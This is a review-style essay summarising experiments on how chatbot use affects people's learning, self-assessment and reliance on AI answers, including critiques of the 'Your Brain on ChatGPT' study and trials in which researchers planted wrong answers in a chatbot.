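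Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, says that people who used AI developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search. They put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and contained fewer facts. The result held even when both groups had seen the same core facts, so missing information cannot fully explain it. Melumad and Yun think people learn by having to find, compare and combine sources, and that a finished summary removes the need to do this.

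The researchers also had 1,501 people rate the advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the advice from AI users less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Written advice is an indirect measure of understanding, because a person can understand a topic and still put little effort into writing about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that the early experiments used hypothetical situations. The findings also concern people starting a topic from scratch, so they provide little evidence on whether it helps to ask a chatbot something narrower, such as what one clause in a contract means.

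*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) has had the most publicity of any study in this area, and its results have been among the most overstated. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, 18 in each group, while sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Each person completed three sessions under the same condition. In a fourth session, 18 of them returned, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools while those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The sessions spanned four months.

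The ChatGPT group had trouble quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. The EEG measured connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different parts of the brain moved together. It was strongest in people writing unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users who now wrote unaided had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as "under-engagement".

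Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise a long list of objections:

- A study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and some comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for false positives, which become likely with that many.
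- A "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections does not measure how active a brain was. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group.
- The results section says that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, while the discussion says the opposite.
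- People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used nothing, which is hard to square with the idea that relying on tools in general builds up a "cognitive debt".

The poor quoting also has a simple explanation, which is that people cannot easily recite sentences they did not write. This is a problem if they have to defend the essay in a meeting, but it is not evidence of a failing memory. Stanković and colleagues add that understanding an essay's argument matters more than reciting a line from it, and that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers.

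The study also does not show lasting harm. EEG records brain activity during a task, and pasting text takes less of it than composing. To show damage, the researchers would have had to measure people's unaided writing before and after months of using ChatGPT. The fourth session comes nearest, but it had very few participants, and the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already done it three times. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to use words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot". Still, the press had some basis for its alarm, since the paper's own abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

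### Experiments that found learning gains

The strongest evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. A random half could use any generative AI and had a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) open. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

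On the first test, students who could not use AI scored 56.3%, and students who could scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the difference was 5.1 points. Only 68% of the students who could use AI did so. If the whole gain came from them, their scores on the first test rose by about 10 points on average.

Their first essays were barely better than the other group's. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, their essays were clearer and more relevant. In the Turkish study, by contrast, AI improved the work at the time but worsened later performance.

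How students spent their time helps explain the gains. Those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The test covered the topic rather than writing skill, so the AI reduced work that mattered little for the test and left more time for reading and searching, which mattered more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, the AI took over coding and debugging, the skills the quiz tested. Contractor and Reyes also found that students with AI enjoyed the session more.

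The exact figures need some caution, partly because the first test had only five questions. AI access also led more students to break the rules during that test, although the researchers calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. Most of the gain lasted a week in both versions of the paper, but it grew slightly in the March 2026 draft and shrank by about a quarter in the July version. In the March draft, the researchers also warn that students who use AI mainly to get through other assignments quickly could still learn less overall.

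Tutoring systems designed for learning have done well in other trials. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT hints produced a significant gain over no help, though the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. In an autumn 2023 trial with fewer than 200 physics students at Harvard University, students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their rooms as from their usual class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*. Harvard students are unusually well prepared, and few workers have a tutor built for the exact task they need to learn.

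Reviews that pool many studies report better results for AI than the experiments on programmers do. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025, which mostly found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer studies, or between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

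Averages like this can hide wide variation between trials. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials of language models as personal learning aids, with 955 participants. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations, about twice that in the Middlebury experiment. But a new trial would be expected to find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. A college that introduced such a tool therefore could not predict from these trials whether its students would learn more or less. A pooled average will also overstate learning if some of the studies scored work that students did with the chatbot still open, which is Yan and colleagues' complaint about education research.

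### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In several of these experiments, people who asked the AI to explain things did better afterwards than people who asked it to do things. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the engineers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
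| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The first 12 people averaged 33% and the other 12 averaged 69%, about the same as engineers without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts also finished slightly sooner than the group without AI. Asking better questions may let a worker have both the speed and the learning, but these results don't establish that.

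The experiment cannot show that the way people used AI caused their quiz scores, because Shen and Tamkin randomised who had AI, not how they used it. Engineers who ask about concepts may be more curious or more able, and might have scored 65% with any tool or none. Someone who is lost is more likely to just paste in an error message. Shen and Tamkin also used the quiz scores to decide which patterns of use counted as high-scoring, so those patterns were bound to score higher than the others. The 86% figure comes from two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish cause.

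Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Participants who mostly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems alone, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 37 people who had access to the assistant and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. The assistant is unlikely to explain their higher score if they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although a short initial test of three easy problems showed no significant difference. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

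The Middlebury students divided in a similar way. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of AI users as working with the AI, mostly by having it explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The first group kept their gains on the test a week later, but the second group wrote better essays only while they had the AI. This again compares people who chose different methods.

The Turkish school experiment provides better evidence because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot. Students with the tutor version could not simply get the answer from it, and they avoided the drop in exam scores. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the tutor version also had access to the correct solutions and the ordinary chatbot did not.

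### Whether people notice

The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than students without AI, but did not think they had. Those who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better than those without AI, but they had not. The researchers surveyed the students at the end of each session, after the exam, so taking the exam had not corrected these beliefs.

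A well-known study of university physics classes, from before chatbots, suggests why. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with classes in which students worked through problems. Students in the problem-solving classes learned more but felt they had learned less, according to the summary in University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Active learning*. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) explains that people make this kind of error when they take the strain of a useful study method as a sign that it isn't working. A fluent chatbot explanation would produce the opposite mistake, because it takes little effort to follow and so feels like understanding.

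Other studies have found a similar mismatch. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than students using traditional methods, but scored lower on a test. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with AI had a better attitude to the course but produced weaker lesson plans.

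But people sometimes judge AI's effects on them accurately. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used AI felt they had learned less, and apparently they had, according to Melumad. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how much AI had changed their test scores. Those who had used it came close to the true average, while those who hadn't guessed too high. Among Oertel and colleagues' participants, who had just worked on both kinds of code, 36% said they understood their own code better.

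People who notice that they understand less when they use AI may still keep using it. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment reported a weaker understanding of the code when an agent had written it, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A worker could sensibly make the same choice if nobody will ever ask them about the code.

So a worker's statement that AI helped them understand something has some value, but it is unreliable in a different way from a misjudged number of hours, because people at least know they are estimating when they give a number of hours.

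### Loss of skill over months

Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. Liu and colleagues cite recent work on medical training that uses the term "never-skilling" for failing to learn. Shen and Tamkin's engineers had never known Trio, so they had no Trio skills to lose. Most experiments in this area also study failure to learn a skill, and they tested people within minutes or, at most, about a week. *The calculator analogy* points out that chatbots have not existed long enough for studies of their long-term effects.

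The evidence on experienced workers is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes mention two studies of people in real jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI helped customer-support agents learn. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of lost skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies after they began using AI routinely. The second study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result, and the AI highlights suspicious tissue on video instead of generating text. The study still suggests that people who use AI may lose skills they have already mastered, a risk the classroom experiments can't test.

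Some evidence on students covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues report that Barcaui's trial found that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework performed worse, and that the effect lasted. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions about the material. The same could be happening to trainee accountants and junior lawyers, but their employers rarely give them supervised tests that could detect it.

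## Experiments on confidence and the checking of AI answers

People with access to AI usually produce better answers than they would alone, but they are poor at judging how good those answers are. In one test of logical reasoning, people using ChatGPT solved about 13 of 20 problems and thought they had solved about 17. In other experiments, researchers planted wrong answers in a chatbot, and people who asked it for help accepted most of them. Neither result proves that people were careless, because checking everything a good adviser says can take more time than it saves.

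### Scores and guesses on a law school test

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 US adults 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test. The problems involve analysing short arguments and need no legal knowledge. Participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open next to the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

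| | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The average guess in the first study was higher than anyone's actual score, since the best participants got 16.

People can perform better with AI and still judge their own performance less accurately. For example, someone who would solve 10 problems alone and guess 12 might solve 13 with ChatGPT and guess 17. Their score rises by three points but their guess rises by five, so they overestimate by four points instead of two. Answers in the first study fit this pattern. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, which implies that ChatGPT improved their score by 4.9 points. The gain was about 3.5 points when measured against 3,543 people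 who had taken the same test without AI for an earlier study.

However, the second study gives no sign that AI makes self-estimates worse, because people without it overestimated their scores by just as much. Those who used ChatGPT made about seven mistakes and thought they had made three, while the others made about ten and thought they had made six. The idea that AI worsens self-estimates comes from the first study, in which the researchers' statistical model put the bias at about twice that of the earlier sample. The headline of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* therefore goes further than the evidence.

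Participants were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second study, this figure was almost the same with AI (62%) and without it (61%). A worker who rechecked only the answers they felt least sure about would therefore do only slightly better than one who rechecked answers at random.

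People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, though they did not score any higher. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated knowledge accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in overestimation. Because participants rated their own knowledge, the link could be due to people who overrate themselves on one thing also doing so on another. A correlation this weak cannot show that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

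Using ChatGPT hardly changed people's estimates. Before the first study, participants expected to solve 16.0 problems with it, and afterwards they thought they had solved 16.5. METR's developers also kept almost the same estimate after weeks of work. If estimates usually change this little, a better model could turn overestimates into underestimates. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 13.65 on these problems by itself. Someone who used a model that solved 19 and still guessed 17 would probably underestimate their own score.

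In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* found that participants underestimated how well they would do on a six-question final test. Those who had worked without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.9 questions, and those who had used it by 0.5 to 0.7. The differences between groups could be due to chance.

### Wrong answers planted in a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested what people do when an AI assistant is wrong, using seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

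Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, a third of whom had no chatbot.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table gives the share of puzzles solved in the first experiment and in a later one that tested incentives.

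| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time slightly improved people's accuracy, because its right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. Accuracy averaged 51% across the two conditions, about 5 points higher than people achieved alone. Their confidence rose more than twice as much, from 65% to 77%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that AI advice has this effect even when it is wrong and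 people are rewarded for accuracy.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. That figure exaggerates the harm, because the wrong answers the researchers planted were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

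In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people saw those answers only on the 52.8% of puzzles where they asked for help. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives a rough estimate of 27 points for the puzzles where they asked. So people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers, but only about 27 of those replaced an answer that would have been right. In most of the other cases, the person would probably have made a mistake without help.

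The third experiment, with 450 people, offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, along with immediate feedback on whether they were right. This raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they rejected from 20% to 42%. It also made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and when they worked alone. But a wrong chatbot answer still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, while it lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without rewards. The incentives seem to have made people think harder in general, and it is unclear whether this specifically protected them against the chatbot's mistakes. The comparison with working alone is rough because each person did only one puzzle alone. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so they cannot say which made the difference.

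In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy whether or not people had help. People working alone solved 33% of the puzzles with the limit and 47% without it. When the chatbot was right, people who used it at least twice solved 71% with the limit and 80% without it. When it was wrong, they solved 12% with the limit and 20% without it.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoy demanding thinking or did better on a short intelligence test were more likely to resist them. Lee and colleagues' survey similarly found that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but these experiments add evidence from the answers people gave.

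### When it makes sense to follow the AI

Someone who believes an adviser is right more often than they are should usually take its advice, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) likewise describes relying more on an AI that one judges to be more accurate as rational. On the law school problems, a person who copied ChatGPT's answer every time would have averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people who worked with it. About 59% of participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study said they relied on it heavily, and this does not seem to have lowered their scores.

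Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the chatbot. If it had usually been right when they used it elsewhere, following it was reasonable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also gives limited time and attention as one reason people accept output without checking it.

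Following a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a person failed to think. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour such as quickly accepting a plausible answer. Its participants had 15 minutes for complex tasks, so they may have been managing their time sensibly.

A person who defers sensibly to AI will follow it less after learning that it is often wrong, and will check its answers more when a mistake would be serious or easy to find. Someone who has stopped thinking will make neither adjustment, and will feel equally sure of good and bad answers.

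Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that come close to such a test. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, then tested whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

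When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. People can therefore learn to discount an assistant that is often wrong, but they need to find out when it was wrong, and participants did not work this out from four conversations alone.

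Participants' trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared advisers, people trusted AI 83% of the time and other people 65%. Many office tasks resemble the version without feedback, since nobody promptly tells a worker that a summary left out the most important paragraph.

Shaw and Nave's results show signs of both kinds of behaviour. People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, and they rejected wrong answers much more often when given feedback and a bonus, which suggests that many were still judging the answers. But after each puzzle, people reported being about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. That is harder to defend as a sensible strategy, because someone who knowingly relies on an adviser they can't check should have some doubt.

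People can also trust AI too little. In question-answering games studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer. One of the strongest teams was among those that ignored good advice. Seeing a few mistakes can reduce people's trust in a system more than its record justifies. A workplace that only tried to make staff more suspicious might therefore lose more by rejecting correct answers than it gained by catching wrong ones.

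### Consultants and a misleading task

People find it hardest to judge when to defer to AI if it is reliable on one task and unreliable on another that looks similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at BCG. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

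About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks related to developing a new product, which GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster on average and produced better work. The other half had to use figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

| Business problem | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
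|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time, minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI worked faster and wrote more coherent answers, but they were wrong more often. A manager who judged their work by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate groups. Those who had received an introduction to prompting did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

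The paper reports that consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be correct, but the gap is 19 percentage points, or about 22% of the score without AI. The researchers chose the task to make the AI fail, so the result does not estimate how often AI harms consulting work. A newer model might solve the same problem easily. The experiment is still evidence that skilled people working in their own field could not reliably tell when a task was beyond the tool's abilities.

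### When mistakes become rare

As models improve, people have less reason to check their answers because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose an assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong, each missed mistake wastes two hours, and checking catches 80% of mistakes. Each check then saves an average of 4.8 minutes (120 × 0.05 × 0.8), so a three-minute check is worthwhile. If the assistant gets only one answer in 200 wrong, the average saving falls to about 29 seconds, and it is sensible for a worker to stop doing three-minute checks.

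When an assistant improves, the total number of missed mistakes may fall even if people stop checking its answers. For example, if an assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers and people catch 40 of them, 10 are missed. If a better assistant makes five mistakes and nobody checks, five are missed. But people also give a better assistant bigger jobs. If each missed mistake then does more than twice as much harm, the total harm is greater than before.

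It also takes longer to learn how reliable a good assistant is. Someone who has checked 20 answers and found no errors can be fairly sure only that the error rate is below about 14%. To be equally sure that it is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 answers and find no errors. Few people will do that, so trust in a very accurate tool is likely to come from general impressions and reputation.

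People are also worse at spotting rare problems. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises well-documented research showing that people monitoring for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. That research mostly concerns this kind of monitoring, and reading an AI-written contract may be different. When mistakes are rare, reviewers also get less practice at recognising them. They already lose practice by no longer doing the work themselves, and the experiments on unaided performance suggest that this loss can matter.

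The experiments with planted mistakes cannot show how large this problem is. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, and Jones and colleagues' worst assistant was always wrong. Testing people with an assistant that makes one mistake in 200 would be closer to what users of good models experience, but it would take far more answers per person.

### Ways to keep people checking

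Cognitive forcing functions are methods that make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a program can make users read the source first, highlight the relevant parts or write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these methods can reduce overreliance, but *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other work in which such methods made people more inclined to defer to the AI. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

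*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) says that the benefits often come with lower usability and user satisfaction. It also notes that most earlier studies used multiple-choice questions with a right answer, so their results may not apply to writing a report or a strategy.

Answering first can also use up the time AI was supposed to save. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and two with AI, a worker who has to do it by hand before using AI spends 12 minutes on it. Doing this for a random tenth of tasks would raise the average time per task only from two minutes to three. It would also keep workers in practice and let them compare their answers with the AI's, but ordinary checking would still have to catch mistakes in the other tasks.

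The effects of showing people an AI's uncertainty depend on the format. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The other two formats made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking relations also led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they reported relying on the AI more. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which would be a mistake if the AI had low uncertainty about a false statement.

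General warnings may achieve little, because a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in *Medical Education* in which "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings failed, according to the trial's title.

Explanations can help if they make a mistake easier to find. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which easy-to-understand explanations reduced overreliance, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. A link to the exact paragraph behind a claim should therefore help more than a long argument for the answer. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people usually still followed those answers.

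*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how much they offloaded to an AI assistant. However, it did not make their predictions of their test scores significantly more accurate, and they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Telling people whether answers were right has produced the clearest improvement. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, this feedback allowed people to distinguish good assistants from bad ones. Employers can provide it for work with a known outcome, such as a forecast or code that has to pass tests, but it may arrive weeks later. For work such as summaries and advice, someone would have to establish the right answer first, and having an expert do that for even a small sample would use up some of the time saved.
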